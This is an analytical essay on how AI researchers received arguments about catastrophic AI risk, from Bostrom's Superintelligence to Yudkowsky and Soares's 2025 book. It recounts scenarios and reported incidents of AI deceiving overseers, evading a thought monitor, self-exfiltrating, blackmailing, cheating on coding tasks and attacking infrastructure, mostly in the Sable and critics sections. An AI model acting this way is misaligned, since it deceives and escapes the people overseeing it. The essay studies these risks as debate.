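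The experts agreed more about what researchers should do than about how large the risk is. While 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% said that people generally overstate them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least roughly a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone who thinks the risk is 1% may find a forecast of 50% exaggerated and still want researchers to work on the risk.

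For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies.

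This could be because company researchers see unreleased models and know how much their own work has sped up. It could also be because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join these companies, or because colleagues there reinforce one another's expectations. Twenty-five interviews aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The interviews also took place before AI began to do a large share of the companies' research, so the academics may have changed their minds since.

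### What signing the 2023 statement commits someone to

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war, is less detailed than any of these surveys, but its signatories are named. They include Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Tan, 2025, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*). The organisers kept the statement to one sentence because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

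A text this short can attract people who agree on little else. It gives no probability, date or mechanism. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 90% could sign it, and so could someone who thinks it is 1%, since few people would accept a 1% chance of everyone dying. A signatory might expect terrorists to use AI to make a pandemic but find a takeover by misaligned AI far-fetched. Signing also does not commit anyone to stopping AI development, and the company heads who signed went on building more powerful systems.

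The statement is good evidence that some of the best-informed people in the field consider extinction from AI a serious possibility, but it is poor evidence of how many researchers agree with them, because it doesn't record who declined to sign. The surveys are better evidence of that because they allow people to answer no.

Researchers' support for a policy is weak evidence of how likely they think catastrophe is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could hold that position because they put the chance of extinction at 50%, because they put it at 2%, or because they worry about jobs.

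## How researchers received the books of 2014 to 2024

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument from conference papers and mailing lists to general readers, and computer scientists began to answer it in public. Much of what they disagreed about could not be tested then. Some of it now can be, and the evidence since has gone against Bostrom on some points and against his critics on others.

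### What *Superintelligence* added

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, reviewed Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures*. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work, which was mostly conference papers, edited volumes and books by journalists. He thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people could ignore the risks for now, but had not settled whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

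In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who leads the open-source project OpenCog, traced nearly all of the core ideas in Bostrom's book to Yudkowsky, who had spent about fifteen years setting them out in blog posts and emails. He thought Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to belong to an exclusive club, while Bostrom made the same ideas presentable to sober adults.

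Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended the book, and Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, also counts Sam Altman among Bostrom's admirers. Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, of which $1.5 million went to a centre led by Bostrom. At the end of 2015 Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI, one of the companies now competing to build what the book warned about.

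Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking were not AI researchers. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered with a list of researchers who shared their concern. One was Stuart Russell, who credited Omohundro and Bostrom with explaining how misaligned goals and growing capability could together cause "species-ending problems".

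### Possible or probable

Goertzel mainly objected that Bostrom showed catastrophe to be possible and then wrote as if it were likely. The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals a mind could have in principle, and Goertzel replied that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao. He pointed out that Bostrom called a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" when it argued only that doom was plausible, and wrote no matching chapter about utopia.

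Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, similarly observed in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that Bostrom never gave a probability of disaster but wrote as though it were at least one half. Bostrom's hedges make it hard to tell whether this reading is right. For example, he expected a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents to seek survival and resources, and Goertzel asked whether that meant 90% of them or 0.01%.

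Goertzel also argued that people would design, teach and work with an AI rather than pick one at random from all possible minds, and that its descendants would not be random either. This remains one of the best points made about the book, and Thorstad later used much the same objection against the power-seeking theorems.

Goertzel's attack on goal preservation is less reassuring than he seems to have intended. He expected an AI system that builds only successors sharing its goals to lose to a competitor that builds the most powerful successors it can. The future might then belong to systems with no attachment to their own goals or identity, which would be a problem for Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. But systems selected only for power might not be any kinder to people, and Goertzel left open whether they would be.

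### Intelligence as a single quantity

Bostrom described an intelligence explosion with a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If an AI does all the work of improving itself, whether its progress explodes depends on how fast recalcitrance rises as the AI improves.

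Brundage collected three doubts about this picture. Katja Grace had looked for evidence that technologies improve faster when they get more funding, and found surprisingly little. Robin Hanson thought intelligence meant having many good mental tools, with no single way to improve them all, so no one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio suspected that AI might hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, which in the equation means recalcitrance that rises very steeply. He suggested that a similar wall might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Bengio has since changed his mind about the danger and signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Hanson's prediction has been more accurate so far, since several companies have models of similar ability.

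Davis objected that Bostrom's expectation of a rapid takeoff depended on treating intelligence as a single number with almost no upper limit. He also doubted that more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. He added that running a machine faster only saves time, because a machine ten times slower can do the same work in ten times as long.

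Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI in February 2015, in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He pointed out that Bostrom had called the equations illustrations and said that one could describe intelligence as a profile of many abilities. The argument also works without the word "intelligence", since Good's feedback loop requires only a program that is better than people at programming. The program's other reasoning abilities may improve along with that one.

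Bensinger said that saving time was exactly the worry. A community of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. He conceded in a note that if a discovery first required a huge particle accelerator, building it might matter more than thinking speed. Pinker later pressed the same point on Aaronson. Bensinger's reply answers the complaint about a single number, but the actual speed of progress remains as uncertain as Davis thought.

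The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence complained that Bostrom used technical terms such as "Bayesian rational agent" loosely, and that this impressed lay readers but put off experts. He compared the intelligence explosion to the history of machine tools. People used machine tools to make more precise ones, but each gain in precision was harder than the last, and nobody reached perfect precision.

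Lawrence also thought Bostrom neglected uncertainty. Small errors in a forecast grow, so extra computing power soon stops helping. If errors double every two days, for example, a machine with measurements a thousand times more accurate can forecast only about twenty days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. This is a good argument against an all-knowing machine, but a weaker one against a machine that needs only to predict better than its human opponents, who face the same uncertainty.

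Lawrence's best criticism was that Bostrom said almost nothing about data. The breakthroughs of the time came from using old methods with far more data and computing power, and Lawrence expected future advances to come the same way, as language models later did.

### Whether ethics is one of the easy problems

Bostrom thought it would be extremely hard to give a machine human values. Davis thought that understanding ethics was "one of the easier problems facing AI", and that a machine clever enough to manipulate people would need to understand their morals anyway. He proposed choosing admirable dead people, whom the AI could not manipulate, and telling it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." He offered this as a minimum standard that would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving anyone.

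Davis opposed letting a machine work out a better morality for itself, as Bostrom hoped it might. He thought it could conclude, like the king in *Gulliver's Travels*, that humans are odious vermin, and that people would be entitled to resist even if it was right. He said he would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 1700 than with one that worked out its own.

Bensinger answered, as Soares later did, that a machine could understand morality without adopting it. He added that programmers who tried to implement the rule before they had a very capable AI would have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code, while those who waited for a capable AI to do it would already need some reason to trust its answer.

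Davis has turned out to be right about the first half of that dilemma. Language models learned from text what Gandhi would probably have disapproved of, so nobody had to write a definition of him. Developers now describe the conduct they want in ordinary language and train models to follow it. The second half remains much more convincing, because a model's ability to describe what Gandhi would want doesn't show that it will act accordingly.

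Davis was too confident about switching a machine off. He suggested putting a device inside each robot, out of its reach, that would cut the power or set off a small grenade when signalled. This could work for a machine in one place, but it is little help against software that can move to other computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, or when nobody realises in time that they should send the signal.

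### Who should build it

Brundage thought the book had too little on policy. Bostrom wanted society to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage called this principle hard to disagree with, but thought Bostrom gave little idea of which technologies he meant or how society could do this.

Bostrom's actual proposals alarmed Goertzel more. Bostrom imagined an international project whose scientists might have to live in physical isolation, with a single monitored channel to the outside world. He also imagined that the United Nations might sponsor a project with just one scientist. Goertzel saw in this an old hope of Yudkowsky's circle, that a few brilliant people in a basement would save everyone else. He quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called it "the highway to tyranny". Goertzel preferred open development by many groups, though he admitted that bad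 actors could copy the code. He also correctly expected large companies to lead the field, whatever he or Bostrom preferred.

Davis thought the danger remote, but he was more open than Bostrom to limits on AI research. He had no objection to rules that would halt it far short of human intelligence, and he rejected the idea that people had to accept superintelligence as part of their future. He added that such rules would not need to affect anyone's research in the foreseeable future.

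### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to show that experts did not share Bostrom's concern. In March 2016 the main American association for AI research sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers with a long record in the field. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people replied:

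| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two rows and reported that about 92% of respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". BioEdge quotes comments from two respondents, one who expected superintelligence to take centuries and another who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger".

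Russell had taken part in the poll, and he objected to Etzioni's use of his answer. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. The same figures could have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

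Bostrom, by contrast, had surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers about danger. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. But only 29 replied, and "badly" covers far more than extinction, so the survey is weak evidence of what the field believed.

Dafoe and Russell also noted that Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but otherwise kept his view. Dafoe and Russell were right that a forecast of dates can't show whether experts see a threat. No system met Bostrom's definition in the first ten years, and the 25-year mark falls in 2041, so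 the respondents' dates are not yet refuted.

### Four later books

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described AI's future as a choice among many possibilities, some of them wonderful. He opens with a story in which a secret team uses its AI to make money, produce media and win people over until the team controls the world. The AI does what its makers want, so the story is more about the concentration of human power than about misalignment. Tegmark then covers jobs, weapons and the possibility of AI breaking free. Russell reviewed the book favourably in *Nature*. Etzioni appeared with Tegmark on *Terrified of a future where machines rule?*, from the Seattle radio station KUOW, which introduced both men as more optimistic than Musk.

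Russell's own *Human Compatible* (2019) changed the proposed solution. He blamed the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, and suggested building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what these are. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off. Let U be the value to people of the machine's plan. If the machine acts without asking, it expects to achieve E[U]. If it lets a person veto bad plans, and the person judges correctly, it expects

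E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U]

If the machine estimates that its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 1 and a 30% chance of being worth −1, acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, while accepting a veto is worth 0.7. The coffee robot in Russell's debate with LeCun had no such reason to defer, because it was certain that only coffee mattered.

The result depends on the machine's uncertainty and on the person's judgement. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, accepting the veto is worth 0.7 − e, so the machine does better by ignoring anyone who is wrong more than 30% of the time. A machine that becomes sure of what people want also has less to gain from asking them. Developers would still have to solve the alignment problem of training a system that really has this aim.

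The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in the *New York Times* in October 2019. One of Russell's examples was a superintelligent climate system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of people. Mitchell found it implausible that a machine could be superintelligent yet lack the common sense to know that nobody wanted this. She argued that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that one cannot simply remove these and keep the rest.

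Language models support half of Mitchell's objection, since they readily understand that someone who asks for less carbon dioxide does not want to die. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood that their instructions did not authorise the attack and went ahead anyway. Her objection therefore works against the idea of a machine that misunderstands people, but not against the idea of one that understands them and does something else.

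Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) drew on interviews with many researchers and dealt mostly with systems that already existed. He describes software that scores defendants for parole and bail, and a boat-racing program that earned points by circling through the same targets instead of finishing the race. The book treated unfair algorithms and the fear of runaway AI as one subject, though different groups of researchers had usually studied them. Sceptics had less to dispute in it than in Bostrom's book, because most of the failures Christian described had already happened. But those failures also gave less support to a forecast of catastrophe, since a program like the boat racer demonstrates reward hacking but is not evidence about AI taking control from people.

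In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, estimated the chance that AI and other risks would each cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He put it at one in ten for misaligned AI, one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand for nuclear war. He thought there was about an even chance that AI would surpass people at nearly every task in that time, which implies roughly a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if it does.

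Ord warned that his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so his figure for AI might be anywhere from 3% to 30%. A year later, Carlsmith calculated an initial figure of 5% for a shorter period and showed which premises produced it. Ord's number is easier to remember, but critics have less to examine.

### What has aged badly

The objection that the danger was too distant to study has weakened the most. The *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, comparing concern about it to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". The argument was weak even when the danger looked distant, because nobody knew how long the research would take. Inverse reports that Etzioni's institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam, and that no team scored above 60%. The institute's own program scored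 over 90% in 2019.

Etzioni's better argument was that people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with the ability to act independently. In 2016 he joked to GeekWire that self-driving cars were not going to band together and take over City Hall. The distinction is sound, but companies have since built agents that act independently, because customers find them useful. In July 2026, hundreds of these agents banded together without anyone's permission.

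Etzioni later proposed watching for "canaries", warning signs that would justify concern. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post *new article from oren etzioni* replied that this helps only if the signs appear well before human-level AI.

Bostrom's warnings about machines that take a stated goal literally have aged worst of the book's arguments. He thought it almost hopeless for programmers to write human values into code by hand, because any definition of a moral term would have to end in machine operations and the addresses of memory registers, and he explored ways for an AI to learn values instead. But in several of his examples a machine obeys too literally, such as one that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Goertzel objected in 2015 that this was a problem for one simple way of building AI, and that a system might instead absorb complicated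 human values through its dealings with people. That is closer to what happened, though Goertzel allowed that such a system might learn the wrong lesson.

At least one later critic did say that programmers have to supply an AI's goals. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, published in 2024, credits Bostrom with moving AI safety from "silly" to "serious", but argues that his machines are too human. It says that code contains nothing like desire. But the CoinRun agent, which had no desires as far as anyone knows, learned to run to the right even though its makers had rewarded it for getting the coin.

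### How Bostrom's position has moved

After *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book on what life might be like if AI solved humanity's problems, Bostrom surprised many readers with a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In it he argues that for people now alive, even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure ageing. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

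His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that with ageing cured they would have 1,400. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the cure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom then allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time. For many assumptions he recommends developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before using it fully, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

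The model counts only people who already exist, and its conclusion depends heavily on that choice. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during the delay, while the lower risk would save an expected 82 million, or one percent of the world's population. The delay would therefore be bad for people now alive, but it could be an excellent choice for anyone who also counts all the generations that extinction would prevent.

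Bostrom took that wider view in *Superintelligence*, where he called reducing existential risk humanity's principal moral priority. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he wrote in an introduction that he had planned to analyse the wider view too but had left it for later work, which "might never get done". He added that other factors would matter in judging what is best overall.

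*Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, a 2026 interview, calls the paper "quite a leap" from Bostrom's earlier views. His emphasis has changed, but he had already weighed speed against caution in 2003. His paper that year, which contains the paperclip example, concluded that people would minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence as soon as they could do so with great care.

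Häggström, who had defended the orthogonality thesis against Müller and Cannon, was dismayed. In *full speed ahead* he writes that Bostrom mostly favours rushing, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom has not withdrawn the claim that misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, but he now asks how much of that risk people alive today should accept. Yudkowsky and Soares, who see much the same danger, want governments to ban the technology.

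## How researchers received If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. Kraus places it in the line of popular books from *Superintelligence* through *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*, and thinks its remedy sets it apart, because Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop trying to build thinking machines. Some of its toughest reviews came from people who also fear superintelligence.

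### What the book claims

Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They were not worried about any system that existed in 2025, and they give no date for the first dangerous one. They expect people to build superintelligence eventually, because company heads say they are trying to, AI could take over the work of AI research, and no law of physics prevents it.

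The book claims that human extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligent AI without first understanding it far better. In *Book Review* (2025), Alexander writes that MIRI is cagey about how likely it thinks extinction is, but seems to put the probability at 95 to 99%.

The first part of the book makes the general case, and most of it concerns the argument's second premise, that AI will have goals its makers did not intend. Besides the evolution analogy, Yudkowsky and Soares use an imaginary chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users chatting. They describe what Mink might do as a superintelligence, depending on how its training went wrong. In the simplest version, it cages people and makes them chat all day. With a small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the real ones. With a larger one, it prefers strings of nonsense that trigger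 its response to a good chat, much as opioids trigger the brain's response to real rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many such complications, which nobody could predict. Mink would keep saying that it wanted pleasant chats with people until it was powerful enough to do as it liked.

### The story of Sable

The second part is a story, offered as an example and not a forecast. A company called DeepAI trains a model named Sable, which becomes smarter the more chips it runs on at once. DeepAI runs it on all of its chips for sixteen hours to see how many hard mathematical problems it can solve. The company has told Sable not to improve itself, and a smaller AI watches its thoughts for signs of that. Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the smaller AI does not recognise, and while thinking that way, it concludes that improving itself and escaping would both help.

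DeepAI plans to release only a weaker version to the public. Sable knows how the company will train that version, and arranges its own work so that the training passes on its wish to escape. After the release, the least closely watched copies find one another. They steal the full model from DeepAI, pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency and run a copy that nobody monitors. Sable also gets help from people who think it is their boyfriend.

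Sable does not kill everyone yet, because it still needs people to keep the power on. It also puts off becoming a superintelligence because it has its own alignment problem and can't be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals. Instead it releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and, a month later, gives its victims an average of twelve kinds of cancer. People desperate for cures give Sable enormous computing power and put AI to work throughout the economy. With those resources Sable solves its alignment problem and becomes superintelligent. Humanity then dies, either because Sable kills people directly or because its factories make the planet too hot to live on.

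Alexander dislikes the story, mainly because of the technique that makes Sable smarter when it runs on more chips. He doubts that anything like it exists, and the story uses it to turn a world of many slowly improving AIs into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares differ from more moderate researchers in expecting this sudden change, so he thinks they should have argued for it. Kraus finds the people in the story too passive because DeepAI does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks.

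AI in Context retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video and changed some of it. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that Sable has abilities the best models lacked at the time, though models might plausibly gain them within a few years. One is reasoning in raw numbers instead of words, which would defeat monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

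### The call for a halt

In the third part, Yudkowsky and Soares ask the leading countries to ban further AI progress by treaty. An international agency would inspect any large collection of AI chips. Collier writes in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in Asterisk, that nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without monitoring, and that the largest training runs use tens of thousands. The signatories would also enforce the ban on other countries, as a last resort by bombing data centres, even if those countries threatened nuclear war.

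The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient, because a limit on chips would not stay effective for long otherwise. If a dangerous model took 20,000 chips to train and better methods halved that number every year, eight chips would be enough within twelve years. Yudkowsky and Soares expect to need the ban for decades, and suggest using the time to raise human intelligence so that smarter people can work on alignment.

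Alexander thinks these measures fit the authors' assumptions and largely copy the rules for nuclear weapons. He never doubted that the major powers could enforce a ban once they had agreed on it, but he wanted to read more about how they might reach agreement. To bring about agreement, the book proposes that leaders say they are open to a treaty if others join, and that everyone else persuade people, protest and vote. Collier reports that mainstream AI safety organisations think the plan could not be carried out, and would ruin the world economy if it were.

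### Readers who mostly agree

The book's admirers include Yoshua Bengio, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Praise from such different people suggests that the alarm has wide appeal, but gives little indication of whether they share the book's near-certainty about extinction or support its proposed treaty. Collier notes that Zvi Mowshowitz and Alexander both recommend the book to general readers, though they are much less sure of its main premise.

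The call for a halt has since gained support among researchers who never thought doom as likely as MIRI does. Paul Christiano once put the chance of doom at about even. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Supporting such a pause does not require believing that extinction is nearly certain.

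### Readers who share the worry but not the certainty

Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%. He favours keeping AI companies honest, helping the more responsible ones stay competitive and studying how models form goals, so that people can respond better when the danger is clearer. He says MIRI considers these measures as inadequate as wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

Alexander also wonders whether the book defends the right step in its argument. People hear of many possible disasters, such as collapsing sperm counts or dying insects, that would change everything if they were real. Most people can't evaluate them all, so they wait and see, which has often served them well. Fears of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions, and a response on the scale the warnings seemed to demand would have been far worse. But in early 2020 the same habit left countries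 unprepared for Covid. He suggests that a convincing book might spend less time on why alignment is hard and more on why AI should be an exception to this habit. He has no decisive argument for that himself, though he thinks a danger that could defeat any later response should be prevented in advance.

Kraus's review focuses on three questions he thinks the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. On the first, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to three kinds of engineering in which mistakes are hard to survive. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, a nuclear reaction can run away faster than people can respond, and computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker looking for the one case the designers forgot. Kraus replies that analogies can support either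 side. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus answers that nuclear weapons grew out of lethal explosives, while AI has so far grown out of fairly harmless chat assistants.

Kraus's main reason for hope is that AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it could help people see what is happening inside a model, but not that it would find the solution. They think an AI clever enough to do that would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI capable enough to have useful ideas and safe enough to ask for them. The claim about people's judgement is also a problem for the treaty, because if nobody can recognise a correct solution, decades of extra research would not help unless researchers became better at judging. This may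 be why Yudkowsky and Soares put their hopes in more intelligent people.

### Collier on fast takeoff

Collier thinks the book leaves out the premise it most needs, a fast takeoff. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she expects people to get more than one chance. She counts two sentences about fast takeoff in the introduction and finds no defence of the premise anywhere in the book.

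Yudkowsky replied to an early version of Collier's review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. A longer reply on LessWrong, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, called her review disappointing and argued that the "It" in the title means a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world. Collier replied that she had not meant to show that gradual progress would keep people safe. She thinks there is a strong argument that it *might*, and that the book doesn't address that argument adequately. She suspected that the real disagreement was over whether gradual progress gives people more than one try.

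Even if AI progresses gradually, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity. That makes extinction possible, but the book says that everyone will die. With gradual progress, developers would work for several years with systems almost as capable as the first dangerous one, which would give them many chances to find a method that works. Anyone nearly certain of extinction must be nearly certain that developers would waste all of those chances. A fast takeoff would justify that confidence. Without one, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show some other reason that almost every chance would fail.

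Collier also points out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. The book bases much of its case on the fact that developers grow AI by training and can't put morals in by hand. Both arguments could be sound, but readers may reasonably ask what discovery about AI would have changed his conclusion, since it stayed the same even though AI turned out to be built very differently.

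### Whether the evidence points to alien motives

Barnett and colleagues reject the case altogether. They complain that the chapter on misalignment has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 on Mink, but practically no research on real models. The nearest thing to evidence they found is a list in the online supplement. Its six items are:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people, scheming and writing computer worms
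- several models choosing to let a person die, in an invented scenario, to preserve themselves
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks
- Grok calling itself "MechaHitler"
- ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update
- chatbots drawing users into delusions, psychosis and suicide

Yudkowsky and Soares say we would expect this if AI had alien drives that mostly happen to coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues see only human vices in the list. They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent, and ask why a superintelligent AI with human-like morals would be any worse than a superintelligent person.

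S.K.'s LessWrong post *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* answers that essay point by point. S.K. argues that ordinary human vice does not easily explain why GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it. Grok's outburst may have followed from an instruction only to not avoid politically incorrect claims, and few people would respond to that by playing Hitler. S.K. also argues that a superintelligent person would need other people's cooperation to replace civilisation, while many copies of an AI could cooperate more easily.

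The list is therefore better evidence that training produces unwanted behaviour than that the motives behind that behaviour are alien. Barnett and colleagues are right about most of the items, but Yudkowsky and Soares could drop the word "alien" and still have a case that AI is dangerous. As S.K. says, if AI had human drives, aligning it could be as hard as keeping 1930s Germans from supporting the Nazis.

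### What would count against the thesis

Barnett and colleagues' most serious objection is that nothing could prove the book wrong. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, and don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They say that when models turned out friendlier than expected, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theory had already allowed for this.

The thesis would be false if someone built a superintelligence with roughly today's methods and people were still thriving many years later. But that test comes too late to help anyone decide whether to build it, and people might still dispute the result. If developers succeeded in 2032 after many small improvements, a defender could say that their understanding of AI no longer resembled that of 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares could prevent that dispute by stating in advance how much better people's understanding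 would have to be for the thesis no longer to apply.

Barnett and colleagues make the opposite prediction, that developers will keep finding and fixing faults as AI becomes more powerful, but nobody can fully test that on AI too weak to take over either. Both sides expect increasingly capable and mostly well-behaved assistants until close to the end, so the evidence that has overturned forecasts of slow progress does little to show which side is right. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain, so it counts more heavily against Yudkowsky and Soares, who are, than against Barnett and colleagues.

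Some of their reasoning about evidence is better than it looks. They treat a model's friendliness as weak evidence that it is safe, but its bad behaviour as strong evidence that it isn't. That may seem like having it both ways, but the two can be consistent. Suppose that a safety test has a 10% chance of catching serious misconduct if the thesis is true and a 2% chance if it is false. A bad result multiplies the odds of the thesis by

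0.10 / 0.02 = 5

while a clean result multiplies them by only

0.90 / 0.98 ≈ 0.92

But twenty independent clean results together multiply the odds of the thesis by about 0.18, which is enough to cancel one bad result. Anyone who counts the six incidents as evidence for the thesis must therefore count a long run of good behaviour as evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the results are independent, and a model that can detect tests might pass all twenty for that reason alone.

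S.K. adds that no existing AI has anything to gain from attempting a takeover. The most informative tests would therefore involve models that believe they could get away with misconduct, and would check claims the book makes. For instance, Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict". Researchers could train models in new ways, predict what each will do in unfamiliar situations, and see how often the predictions are right. They could also hide a harmful goal in a model and ask another team to find it. The thesis would look much weaker if such predictions and searches kept succeeding as models became more capable, and stronger if they failed more often.

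### Complaints about the telling

Many objections are about how Yudkowsky and Soares present their case. Barnett and colleagues say that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and they compare the method to theology because it reasons at length about immensely powerful beings that nobody has observed. In one parable, gods compete by designing species. The god of early humans expects to win, but the others can't see how creatures with no claws or poison could. One objects that a species can't get into orbit unless its body evolves to produce rocket fuel. The parable makes it easier to grasp the idea that intelligence brings power, but it gives readers who doubt that the same will happen with AI no new reason to believe it.

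*The Problem*, which MIRI posted on LessWrong in August 2025, makes much the same argument as the book without the parables. It presents the case as a series of plain claims, the first being that AI will not stop at human level. This version should be easier to accept for critics who object only to the parables, but those who think the evidence is thin will have the same complaint about it.

Yudkowsky defends the book's tone in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025). He grants that it may put some readers off, but says people have long been reluctant to sound alarmist and somebody has to say what is happening. Alexander is more bothered by a chapter that answers objections from about 2005, such as the claim that nobody would be foolish enough to connect an AI to the internet. Companies now do so routinely, which makes the book's elaborate hacking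 scenarios unnecessary.

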